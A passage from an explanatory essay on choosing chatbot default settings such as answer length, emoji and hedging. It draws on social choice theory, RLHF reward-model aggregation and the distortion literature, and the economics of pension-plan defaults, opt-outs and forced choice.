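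The researchers gave people chances to act on their opinions, such as by donating possible lottery winnings to a campaign group or, four months later, writing to their senators. Plain ratings predicted this behaviour reasonably well. Votes bought with credits predicted donations significantly better than plain ratings did. On the later tasks, the estimated relationship was at least twice as strong, though this estimate is less certain because fewer people took part. Asking about personal importance gave no statistically clear improvement over plain ratings.

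A company could let users divide credits among settings such as length, emoji and hedging. A screen-reader user might spend 81 of 100 credits on nine votes against emoji. But everyone gets the same budget, including people who care little about any of the settings. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that two people who each cast three votes may not care equally. So the credits show which setting matters most to a user but are a weak guide to which user has more at stake.

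For that comparison, a company would do better to measure what happens to people at different settings. It can test whether beginners complete a task after a short answer, how long screen-reader users take to get through a reply, and whether clinicians miss an exception. These measures are harder to inflate than a rating and mean roughly the same thing for different people, though they don't capture annoyance or pleasure.

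### Protecting the worst-off user

A company that distrusts comparisons of intensity could try to ensure that no group does very badly. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) presents a way to train one model on this principle. The method sorts raters into groups by their choices and trains a model for each group. It then trains a shared model, repeatedly giving more weight to whichever group has the largest regret. A group's regret is the gap between how well the shared model serves it and how well its own model would.

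Using regret avoids a problem with raising the lowest satisfaction score. A group that gives low ratings to everything would always look worst off, and the company would keep adjusting the model for people it couldn't please. Such a group has little regret if even a model tuned just for that group would hardly satisfy it.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on simulated raters. With raters based on opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, it reduced the largest regret of any group from 3.18 under ordinary training to 1.73. With invented personality types, it reduced the largest regret from 4.14 to 3.44 but raised another group's regret from 1.46 to 1.74. So protecting the worst-off group can leave others worse off, though only slightly in these tests.

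If a million users want a setting of 2 and one wants 10, minimizing the largest miss gives 6. A million people are then 4 steps from the setting they want so that one person can be 4 steps away instead of 8. Galton's complaint about cranks applies here, since the most extreme person has more influence than anybody else. The rule also rewards lying. Among the seven users, the one who wants 9 can move the midpoint from 5 to 5.5 by reporting 10.

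Protecting groups instead of individuals limits how far one extreme user can shift the default, but the default then depends on how the company divides users into groups. With squared losses, minimizing the largest average regret of any group gives the mean, 4.29, if all seven users are in one group. It gives 4.67 if the four who want short answers form one group and the three who want more form another, and 5 if each person is a group. Chidambaram and colleagues assume a fixed number of distinct groups, but acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuous spectrum.

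Small groups are also harder to protect in practice. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) examined an earlier method that trains a model to maximize the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. As the minority's share of the population shrank, the answers became worse for that group, probably because the method learns each group's preferences separately and has few ratings from a small group. The paper's alternative also learns from traits that the groups share.

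I think the worst-off rule is easiest to defend as a check on a default chosen some other way. If the check shows that a group loses a great deal, the company can find out whether the loss is real and whether a separate setting would remove it. It can do this without moving everyone else's default halfway to the most extreme request.

### The customer about to leave

Even a company that accepts the case for minimizing users' losses has a commercial reason to focus on users who might leave and overlook the losses of committed ones. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), the economist Michael Spence argued that prices do not reveal how much a firm's committed customers value quality. The firm can see what it takes to win or keep a customer who is barely willing to buy. Committed customers would buy anyway, so the extra value they place on quality doesn't affect sales.

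Suppose a chatbot has ten subscribers. Nine would each value fuller answers at $5 a month, but the tenth, who is close to cancelling, would value them at only $1. If the company wants to keep all ten and charge them the same price, it can raise that price by only $1, which brings in an extra $10 a month. If fuller answers cost $20 a month to provide, the company will not offer them, although they are worth $46 to the subscribers. In general, the firm multiplies the number of customers by what the improvement is worth to the customer closest to cancelling, while the total benefit to customers is their number times the average valuation. Quality can also be too high, if the customer closest to cancelling values the improvement more than the others do.

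Veiga and Weyl similarly find that platforms, including newspapers and broadcasters, cater to the tastes of marginal users instead of average ones. The size of the resulting distortion is less certain. Weyl's *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms* (2010) applied Spence's idea to the prices platforms charge, but a comment by Tan and Wright (2018) showed that its key formulas were misstated. Properly interpreted, the results explain a platform's incentive to change its price slightly, and the total distortion can be very different.

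Users don't usually pay separately for a default setting, but it can affect who stays. Suppose the clinicians at 8 and 9 use a chatbot under a long hospital contract, while the two users at 2 are trying it for free and may leave. A test that counts how many people return next week will favour short answers, even if the clinicians lose three times as much per step. The clinicians will return either way, so the test doesn't measure their loss.

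A company that wants to minimize users' losses therefore has to measure those losses in a random sample of all users, including those who would never leave or complain. It should try several settings on these users, at different distances from the ones they prefer, to learn whether moderate misses are tolerable or already make the answers useless. A retention test cannot show this for users who would stay at any setting.

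## What training on pairwise ratings selects

Companies mostly arrive at settings such as answer length through RLHF, whose built-in rule for combining preferences is neither the median nor the mean.

### From comparisons to a setting

The company first fits a reward model, which gives every answer a single score, to raters' choices between pairs of answers. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

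P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being chosen over the other. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% probability of being chosen, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% probability. The company picks the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

The company then trains the model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If this optimization works perfectly, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(*s* × reward), where *s* is the strength of the optimization. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, training multiplies its odds over the other by 2.7 when *s* is 1 and by 148 when *s* is 5, so a small error in the rewards can have a large effect on the model when *s* is large. Direct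 preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

When the company fits the rewards, it loses the information that raters disagreed, because the Bradley–Terry formula has one reward per answer and no term for who is judging. If three out of five raters prefer the short answer, the fitted rewards are the same as for one person who prefers it 60% of the time.

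### Why the rewards follow Borda scores

An answer's Borda score is how often it beats the alternatives it is compared with, summed over the judges. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that Bradley–Terry rewards put answers in the same order as their Borda scores do.

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, every answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. If the reward model predicted that an answer would win 50% of its comparisons on average, and it actually won 60%, raising its reward would improve the fit. Against the same opponents, a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answers with the highest rewards are the ones that win most often.

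This holds even if the raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but it requires unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give each answer any score, and pairs in which the company draws both answers independently from the same pool. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. A reward model has to estimate scores for answers nobody has rated, and the textbook chapter *Aggregation* notes that companies may oversample long or controversial answers, or have different groups of raters judge different pairs. If people who like brevity judge most of the pairs that contain a long answer, long answers will get low rewards whatever the other raters prefer.

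The result also concerns how the rewards rank answers, not how the model finally behaves. Training raises the probability of high-scoring answers from its starting level, so a model that began with very long answers may end up between its original length and the highest-scoring length.

### Three users at 0 and two at 5

Suppose three users want a setting of 0 on a dial from 0 to 10, and two want 5. Each prefers whichever of two settings is closer to the one they want, and the company compares each setting with alternatives spread evenly along the dial.

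Setting 0 wins every comparison among the three users at 0 but none among the two users at 5, because every setting between 0 and 10 is closer to 5 than 0 is. Its Borda score is therefore 3. Among the users at 0, setting 5 beats only the settings above 5, which is half of its comparisons. It wins all of its comparisons among the users at 5, so its score is 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 3.5, the highest of any setting.

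So training favours 5, although three of the five users would vote for 0. A setting of 5 doesn't minimize losses either. The total distance from the users' peaks is 15 at 5 and 10 at 0. If losses are squared distances, the best setting is the mean, 2, where the total is 30, compared with 75 at 5.

The three users at 0 lose to the two at 5 because they are at the end of the dial. When the setting moves from 0 to 1, each user at 0 starts to prefer the alternatives between 0 and 1, a tenth of the total, to the new setting. Each user at 5 starts to prefer the new setting to the alternatives between 0 and 1 and between 9 and 10, which are two tenths of the total. Each step towards 5 therefore loses 0.3 points among the three users at 0 and gains 0.4 among the two at 5. A user in the middle has twice as much influence as a user at the end, even if both care equally about every step.

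This could easily happen with emoji or caveats, where many people may want none. But it doesn't always happen. For the seven users in the earlier example, the median, 3, scores highest when the alternatives are evenly spread.

### Changing the answers that raters compare

The five users' wishes can stay the same while the winner moves:

| Alternatives in the comparisons | Score of 0 | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Winner |
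|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 10 | 3 | 3.2 | **3.5** | 5 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 5 | **3** | 2.6 | 2 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 5 and from 8 to 10 | 3 | **3.29** | 2.86 | 2 |

All five users prefer 5 to every setting above it, so nobody would choose one of those higher settings. But including them makes 5 win, because 5 wins those comparisons even among the users at 0. If the alternatives are spread evenly on each side of 5, 5 wins when more than a third of them are above it, and 0 wins when fewer are.

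A company can cross that line without noticing. It usually gets its alternatives by sampling from a model, and Halpern and colleagues warn that models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer with different wording or length. Each copy counts as another opponent. If the model pads its answers, many of these opponents would be long, which would favor medium-length answers over short ones.

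*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which two equally common types of user disagree about which of two answers is better, and a third answer rarely appears. Raising the third answer's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two wins.

Shirali and colleagues then looked for the effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They treated the options as competing answers, estimated how much different groups valued each one, and calculated Borda scores. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the mix was enough. These respondents never compared pairs of options, so the figures depend on the estimated values, but they suggest that a substantial minority of rankings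 are unstable.

### How much satisfaction does this cost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the loss in user satisfaction with a ratio they call distortion. They assume each answer gives each user a satisfaction between 0 and 1. Distortion is the highest average satisfaction any model could have achieved divided by the average the trained model achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means the trained model achieves the highest possible average for every population, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half of what was possible.

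The bounds depend on a number β, which describes how reliably raters choose the answer that satisfies them more. At β = 5, a rater picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. In the population behind the proof, a few users get full satisfaction from one particular answer and none from the others, while everyone else gets slight satisfaction from every answer except that one. With the right group sizes, every comparison comes out 50–50. One answer is much better on average, but no quantity of comparisons will show which.

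RLHF can do worse than this minimum. When training doesn't limit how far the model drifts from the original, the distortion is at most the square of the formula's value, or about 6.4 at β = 5. For large β, it can be at least about β, which is twice the minimum. With a limit on drift, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. If the company doesn't draw the two answers in a pair independently, the distortion has no bound.

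The exponential case needs three answers, A, B and C. Most users love C, find A slightly useful and find B useless, while a tiny minority loves only B. Raters nearly always see A or B next to C, and B wins slightly more of these comparisons than A does because of the minority that loves it, so B gets a higher reward than A. The original model almost never writes C, and the limit on drift prevents it from learning to. That leaves A and B, and training pushes the model to B.

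An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the minimum distortion in all of these cases. It looks for a model whose answers no other permitted model's answers would beat on average, without using a single reward. When users have single-peaked preferences over a dial's settings and reliably choose the setting they prefer, only the median passes this test if drift is unlimited, so NLHF would set the dial to 0 for the five users.

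Haghtalab also co-wrote a more favourable analysis, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, with Oko, Ulichney and others. It attributes the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers in the comparisons and the answers the original model writes. For a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards, the paper proves that in a representative case distortion grows in proportion to β × *B*, ignoring logarithmic factors. *B* is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how common an answer is in the comparisons and how common it is in the original model's output. If that ratio never exceeds 100, *B* is only 4.6. With no mismatch, distortion is proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The plain-language summary of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, concludes that disagreement among users is not usually enough to make RLHF break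 down. The paper attributes such failures to extreme mismatch.

The two sets of theorems are compatible. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons match the original model, and the later theorems cover that case. How large the mismatch is in practice remains an empirical question. It should be small if a company collects new comparisons of answers from the model it is about to train, and could be large if it reuses comparisons of another model's answers.

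However, low distortion doesn't mean that RLHF picks the right setting. Suppose a user's satisfaction is 1 at their peak and falls by 0.1 with each step away from it. The five users then average 0.8 at a setting of 0 and 0.7 at 5. The ratio is only 1.14, so RLHF scores fairly well by this measure even though it chooses 5, a setting that most of them would vote to replace.

A method can also do well on average while serving one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated training on people's ratings of four coffees. Even under NLHF, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, compared with 1.08 for a method that could serve different groups different coffees. These gaps are far smaller than the worst cases in the theory, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among a chatbot's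 possible answers.

### Weak preferences and strong ones

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) explains why standard training underweights strong preferences. Under simplifying assumptions about the data, standard training averages raters' preferences, weighting each rater by the variance of their choices. Raters who often waver between answers therefore get much more weight than those who are nearly always certain.

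In their example, 70% of users slightly prefer one answer and 30% strongly prefer another. Standard training favors the majority's answer, however strongly the minority feels. Their proposed fix, the sign estimator, looks for rewards that agree with as many individual choices as possible instead of trying to match the percentages, so only the direction of each majority matters. They prove that this ranks answers by average satisfaction if users' satisfaction is spread symmetrically around the average.

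*The Sign Estimator* tests its method on simulated people modelled on real users, without imposing symmetry. The trained rewards disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of comparisons, down from 12%. The paper's ICML 2026 version adds tests on real feedback data, where the method also predicted preferences better than standard training.

But the symmetry condition is a serious restriction for a shared default. The 70–30 example violates it, and the sign estimator also picks the mild majority's answer there. When preferences along the dial are single-peaked, the estimator learns the majority's ranking, which puts the median first. Symmetry makes the median and the mean the same, so the estimator finds the setting that is best on average when the choice between the two hardly matters. For the five users with lopsided preferences, it would choose 0.

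Shirali and colleagues prove that some such assumption is unavoidable if the comparisons are anonymous, because populations that differ in which answer is best on average can produce identical comparisons. A company can do better if it knows which pairs of judgments came from the same person. If it has a judgment from every type of user on every pair of answers, it can recover the average.

They tried the second approach on length, using real chatbot conversations and three equally common types of simulated rater, who wanted long, short and medium-length text. A standard reward model agreed with the average of the three on 89.6% of test pairs. Keeping only judgments on which all three types agreed raised this to 93.9%, and raised agreement for DPO from 67.4% to 71.7%. So ordinary training did fairly well even when raters wanted opposite lengths, at least when a reward model did the scoring.

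In another of their examples, a third of users strongly want a long summary, a third strongly want a short one, and a third slightly prefer a medium one. Long or short summaries would give higher average satisfaction, but the medium summary has the best Borda score. It wins only about 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so weak optimization would hardly favour it, but strong optimization could make it the norm. The Borda winner here is also the median, a compromise that gives little satisfaction to the users who want a long or short summary.

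### One rater or several

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF can also follow the majority. Because ratings cost money, companies often have only one person judge each pair. Xiao and colleagues prove that if exactly one person judges every possible pair, and some answer wins all of its comparisons, that answer gets the highest reward. They offer this as an explanation for why RLHF works in practice.

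But with one judge per pair, a single person decides each comparison. Suppose the company compares whole-number settings and assigns one of the five users at random to each pair. Setting 0 has a 60% chance of winning each comparison against the settings from 1 to 9, so its chance of winning all nine is 0.6⁹, or about 1%. Usually no setting will win all its comparisons, and the rewards will follow the number of wins. On average, 5 wins seven of its ten comparisons and 0 wins just over six, so the rewards tend to favor 5, as the Borda count does.

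Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule largely incidental. They suggest ensuring it by having several people judge each pair, recording only the majority's choice, and fitting the rewards to those records. This is equivalent to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. On a single-peaked dial, the median wins every contest. The same five users, judging the same evenly spread alternatives, would therefore produce 5 if the company kept their individual votes and 0 if it first reduced each pair to a majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects use the majority verdict, usually because they regard the dissenting votes as noise.

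### Experiments on disagreement and rating scales

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how much such choices matter with real raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. On average, about three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases.

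The researchers then used DPO to train seven models on different versions of these ratings and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, score the results. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. All the versions in the table reduced toxicity compared with an untrained model:

| Treatment of the toxicity ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating, on a five-point scale | −0.242 |
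| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |
| Keep every rating, on a three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Keep every rating, as agree or disagree | −0.198 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than taking the majority rating did. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, since taking the majority turns several ratings into one, and the consensus rule discards most answers. But averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. A more likely explanation is that an average still reflects a minority who found an answer very toxic, while the majority rating leaves them out. The two-point scale also removes the difference between mild and strong objections, but it drops neutral ratings too,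 which leaves less data.

The results also depended on who did the rating. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 0.046. For toxicity, switching from majority verdicts to all the ratings changed the score by 0.084, more than twice as much as switching from men's ratings to women's.

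Ali and colleagues' results show that how a company processes disagreements among raters can change the outcome more than how carefully it balances the panel. A lower toxicity score doesn't show that the raters were happier with the model, because the study measured how much the models changed, not whether people liked the result.

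## The case for the setting fewest users will change

Until now, users who want something far from the shared setting have mostly had to put up with it. If the setting is only a default, they can change it with some effort. This gives the company more reason to choose a default that suits the people who will keep it, rather than move it towards those who will change it anyway.

Economists developed this argument mainly for 401(k) plans, the pension plans that many American employers run. The employer sets a default contribution, such as 3% of pay, and employees can change it. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) proposed choosing the default that the fewest people opt out of. They argued informally that if most people keep a default they are free to leave, they have in effect approved it after the fact.

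### Counting opt-outs

Suppose the seven users have peaks at 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, and each switches if the default is more than one step from their peak. A user who keeps the default loses 1 for each step between it and their peak, and a user who switches loses 1.

| Default | Users who keep it | Their loss | Users who switch | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (commonest peak) | 4 | 2 | 3 | **5** |
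| 3 (median) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4.29 (mean) | 1 | 0.7 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 5 (midpoint) | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

If users could not change the setting, the median, 3, would have the lowest total loss on this straight-line measure. Because they can change it, a default of 2 does better. The users at 5, 8 and 9 switch under either default and lose 1 each, so the choice between 2 and 3 depends only on the four users who want short answers.

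The rule can go wrong even in this small example. If the loss from switching is 2 instead of 1, users will put up with a gap of two steps. A default of 3 now keeps five users and a default of 2 keeps four, so Sunstein and Thaler's rule selects 3. But the total loss is 10 at 3 and only 8 at 2, because several of the users who keep the default of 3 are not very happy with it, and the rule counts only how many users stay, not how well the default suits them. Once the loss from switching exceeds 6, the median has the lowest total loss again, because everyone would keep a default of 3 as if it could not be changed.

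### Procrastination, offset defaults and forced choice

A company can also set no default and make everyone choose. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied a large financial firm that had done this unintentionally. Until November 1997, the firm gave new employees 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the pension plan, and only 5% failed to return it. The firm then moved to a telephone system that left anyone who did nothing out of the plan.

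Of the employees hired between January and July 1997, 69% had joined after three months, compared with 41% of those hired in the same months of 1998. The gap of 28 percentage points shrank to 17 after two years and 5 after three and a half. So the form largely brought forward a decision that people would have made eventually. The firm also replaced paper with the telephone and added features such as loans, so the comparison isn't perfect. Carroll and colleagues think the new features made the plan more attractive. If so, the form's effect was larger than these gaps.

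In their model, people delay for two reasons. The effort of switching varies from day to day, so waiting for a quiet afternoon can be sensible. But people also give too much weight to effort they must make now, so they wait longer than is good for them. As a result, a default that is slightly wrong can do more damage than one that is badly wrong. Suppose a user loses 1 by switching, and each day at the default loses 0.01 times the squared distance from their peak. A user two steps away loses only 0.04 a day, but if they put off switching for 100 days, they lose 4, plus the 1 for switching. A user six steps away loses 0.36 a day, finds this intolerable, and switches at once, losing only 1.

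Carroll and colleagues show that the best policy depends on how much people procrastinate and how widely their peaks are spread:

- If people procrastinate little and want similar settings, the best default is in the center of the range.
- If they procrastinate little but want very different settings, an offset default is best. This lies nearer one end of the range, so that people at the other end switch immediately while those close to it can wait for a convenient moment.
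- If they procrastinate more, forcing a choice is best when peaks are widely spread. If they procrastinate badly enough, it is best however similar their peaks are.

An offset default for answer length might be short. People who wanted full explanations would notice straight away, whereas a medium-length default might mildly annoy users at both ends of the range for months. In the model, peaks are spread evenly, so the offset default doesn't depend on a cluster of users like the one around 2 in our example.

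In theory, a company could also force a choice by picking a default so bad that everyone leaves it. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options*, object that anyone who still fails to act is left with a terrible setting. They argue that it is better to penalize inaction directly. For a chatbot, this would mean asking new users how long they want answers to be, perhaps with samples, instead of giving them one-word replies to make them choose.

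### Real costs and inattention

Some users keep a default they dislike because changing it is a nuisance, and others because they have never thought to change it. The two groups behave the same way but need different policies. In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck (2020) separate the two cases by the share of the apparent burden of switching that is real. If users stay only because switching is a hassle, the share is 1. If they stay only through inattention, the share is 0, because they would lose nothing by switching.

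| Policy for the seven users | Total loss if each switch really costs 1 | Total loss if switching really costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Default of 2 | **5** | 2 |
| Default of 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Forced choice | 7 | **0** |

In both columns, users change a default only when it is more than one step from the amount they prefer. If changing the setting is a real hassle, forcing everyone to choose puts four people through trouble that a default of 2 would have spared them. If users keep the default only because they hadn't noticed the setting, forcing a choice gives everyone the amount they prefer at no extra trouble. Forcing a choice and setting the default to 2 work equally well when half of the apparent hassle is real.

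Goldin and Reck prove that this reversal is general. Unless everyone has the same peak, forcing a choice is the best policy when the real share is low enough and the worst when it is high enough. We cannot infer the share from data on who opts out, because a busy person and an inattentive one both do nothing.

They applied the model to a firm whose employees acted as if leaving the pension default cost about $2,000 on average, for someone on the median salary of $40,000. If more than 8% of that apparent cost was real, about $160 for the median employee, the best default was the one with the fewest opt-outs. If less was real, the firm should have made everybody choose. It is hard to be confident whether the true figure is above or below $160. It is just as unclear how far real effort explains why users don't change a chatbot's answer length. Typing "keep it short" takes seconds, so if people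 put up with long answers for months, inattention or ignorance is a more likely explanation than effort.

### How much each user's opt-out should count

*Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020, revised 2024) gives a more general answer. One of its examples is television brightness. The manufacturer chooses a factory setting, and a customer who dislikes it can find the control and adjust the brightness as finely as they like. The manufacturer has no reason to want a brightness other than the one the customer wants.

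When opt-out costs are small, the best default is the one that keeps the most users, if the manufacturer gives each user the weight

η(1 − 1/(3β)).

Here η (eta) is the effort a user needs to switch settings, divided by the average user's. β (beta) is the weight the user gives to the benefits of a better setting, relative to that effort, when deciding whether to switch. An unbiased user has a β of 1. A user with a β of ½ acts as if the benefits were worth half their true value, perhaps because the effort comes now and the benefits come later.

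The formula follows from comparing what users save and lose by keeping the default. A user with opt-out cost *c* switches only if β times the loss from the default is at least *c*, so they will accept a loss of up to *c*/β. Near a user's peak, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it. If opt-out costs are small, only users with peaks close to the default keep it, and their peaks are spread almost evenly over a narrow range around it. The average of a square over such a range is a third of its value at the edges, so these users lose *c*/(3β) on average. Each also saves *c* by not switching, so the average net gain is *c*(1 − 1/(3β)). Dividing this by the average user's cost gives the weight.

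This gain doesn't depend on where the default is. That is why the manufacturer can use a weighted count of the users who keep the default, and why the rule fails when changing the setting takes a lot of effort.

For an unbiased user, the net gain is two-thirds of the switching cost. At a β of ½ it is one-third, because the user puts up with settings further from their peak. At ⅓ the gain is zero, since the average loss from staying equals the cost saved. Below ⅓ it is negative, because users exaggerate the effort so much that those who stay would, on average, be better off switching. If every user has a β below ⅓, the best default is the one that makes the most people opt out. The formula therefore covers both Sunstein and Thaler's rule and the case for pushing people to choose.

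Weighting users by the effort of switching matters when people who want a particular setting also find it unusually hard to switch. Suppose the users at 8 and 9 are beginners who need 2.5 units of effort to find the control, while the other five users need 1. Four users would keep a default of 2, and only two would keep a default of 8. But if we weight users by effort, the default of 8 wins by 5 to 4. It also has the lower total loss, 6 compared with 8. A company that counted every opt-out equally would give too much influence to experts, who can easily change the setting themselves.

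Weighting users equally is good enough if the effort of opting out and users' biases are unrelated to their peaks and to how sharply their losses rise. The most common peak is the best default only if, in addition, peaks are unrelated to how sharply losses rise, and a given distance from a peak does the same harm anywhere on the scale. Under these conditions, the range of peaks whose users keep the default is equally wide wherever the default is set, and it includes the most users where peaks are most concentrated. If most users have a β below ⅓, the best default is instead the least common peak.

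Controls with only a few settings need a different weight. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell show that the weight is η if the settings are far apart compared with opt-out costs, or if many users want exactly the same value. Nearly everyone who keeps the best default then likes that setting best and loses nothing, so there is no loss for a bias to magnify and the weight never turns negative. This weight suits a control such as OpenAI's low, medium and high verbosity better than the television formula. A company can check whether it applies by comparing how many people choose "medium" when it isn't the default with how many have it when it is. If the numbers are close, the simpler weight is appropriate.

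### When one user's setting affects others

The television formula also assumes that a customer's choice affects nobody else. Suppose instead that other people benefit whenever a user has a higher setting. A higher default helps other people only through the users who keep it. Users with peaks slightly below the default end up with a higher setting than they would have chosen, which benefits others. Users with peaks slightly above it end up with a lower one, which has the opposite effect. These effects cancel out if as many users have peaks just above the default as just below it.

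The default therefore benefits others most at the point where the number of users falls most steeply as the setting rises. On a bell curve, this is the upper inflection point, one standard deviation above the mean. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell prove that as the externality grows, the best default moves from the most common peak towards this point but not beyond it, assuming that opting out takes little effort, bias is mild and losses are symmetric around each peak. If peaks follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the default should be between 5 and 6.5 (the 50th to 84th percentiles). A default of 9 would achieve little because nearly everyone would switch back to their own peak.

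A setting at the end of the range can be an exception. If many users prefer settings near the maximum, a default at the maximum raises the setting some of them use and lowers nobody's, so it can be best even when the externality is small. This could matter for refusal strictness, where the company may have to consider other people's safety.

### How badly can the rule fail?

Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov show that choosing the default with the fewest opt-outs can lead to one that is far from the best, because some people can switch effortlessly. Suppose 30 out of 100 users are experts who want no emoji and can turn them off instantly. Another 25 are newcomers who want a moderate number and find switching difficult, but will switch if they get none. The other 45 are experts who all want different amounts. A default of no emoji keeps 30 users and a moderate default keeps about 25, so counting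 opt-outs favors no emoji. But the experts lose nothing under either default, while a default of no emoji puts the newcomers to the trouble of switching.

Bernheim and colleagues prove that if enough people can switch with no effort, choosing the default that fewest users will change always leads to one end of the scale, where many people's preferred settings coincide. The best default doesn't depend on how many such people there are. They also show how to make the gap between this default and the best one as large as one likes.

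In practice, the damage was usually small. They estimated workers' preferences at three companies and found that when the employer matched contributions, the rule and the true optimum both gave a default of 6% of pay. They then simulated what would happen without matching:

| Company | Best default | Default with fewest opt-outs | Loss from using the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% of pay | 15% | 0.04% of earnings |
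| 2 | 2% | 0% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 6% | 0% | 0.26% |

The rule picked the wrong default every time, but for someone earning $50,000 the losses come to $20, $15 and $130. The $130 loss is not trivial, since it is about a seventh of what the plan was worth to workers at that company. Bernheim and colleagues still judged the approach "a reasonable rule of thumb" in the version published in 2015, *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*.

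Bernheim and Mueller Gastell's simulations support this verdict, with exceptions. When workers differed only in their peaks and 75% opted out, the rule achieved at least 97.8% of the possible improvement over a default of zero. When 40% opted out, it achieved over 95% if the peaks formed one cluster, but only about 80% if they formed two. With two clusters and high opt-out costs, the rule puts the default in the gap between them, just close enough that people from both stay with it, whereas the welfare-maximizing default is near the larger cluster. The same problem occurs with our seven users when switching costs 2.

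Equal weights also did badly when the workers with the highest peaks faced much higher opt-out costs. When the correlation between peaks and opt-out costs was 0.8, equal weights never achieved 95% of the possible improvement, while the proper weights achieved over 99% as long as more than about half of the workers opted out.

### What carries over to a chatbot

Some of the theory suits a chatbot well. A user who knows how can easily change the length of an answer, and the company usually has no reason to want a different length than the user does. The company can also give random groups of users different defaults and count how many opt out, which is harder for an employer with one pension plan.

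The company has to be careful about what it counts as a change, though. A user who types "shorter, please" has rejected the default for that conversation without opening the settings menu, and may have to ask again tomorrow. A user who switches to a rival chatbot has rejected the default too. If the company counts only menu changes, a default that drives people away could look like a success.

A bigger problem is that the theory assumes users know their peaks. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell consider the effort of opting out, such as finding the procedure and filling in the form, but leave to future research the effort of working out what one wants. A television viewer can judge brightness by looking at the screen, and a chatbot user can judge an answer's length and emoji by reading it. But to know how much hedging they need, users would have to know how reliable the answer is. Those who find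 caveats irritating may turn them off without realizing what they were for.

Carroll and colleagues make a similar distinction within pensions. Workers seem to have a fair idea of how much they should save, so forcing them to choose a savings rate is reasonable. They know much less about how to invest the money, so a well-chosen default is better. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could ask new users how long its answers should be but should not make them choose how much it hedges.

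The default can also influence what people want. Thaler and Sunstein (2003) wrote in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* that preferences are often "ill-formed" and that defaults inevitably affect choices. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov estimated that 60% of workers acted as if switching away from the default had a cost, which averaged more than $4,000 among them for someone earning $50,000. When they allowed for the default shifting workers' preferences towards it, the average fell to a more believable $67. If chatbot users come to regard the default length as normal, few opt-outs may show only that they have got used to it, and a different default might have become just as popular.

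The theory also assumes that a control exists and that users know about it. If a setting is fixed, nobody can opt out, whatever its value, so the rule gives no guidance. The controls OpenAI added to ChatGPT in December 2025, for instance, did not cover hedging. Users could ask in their own words for fewer caveats, but this worked only if they thought to ask and the model complied.

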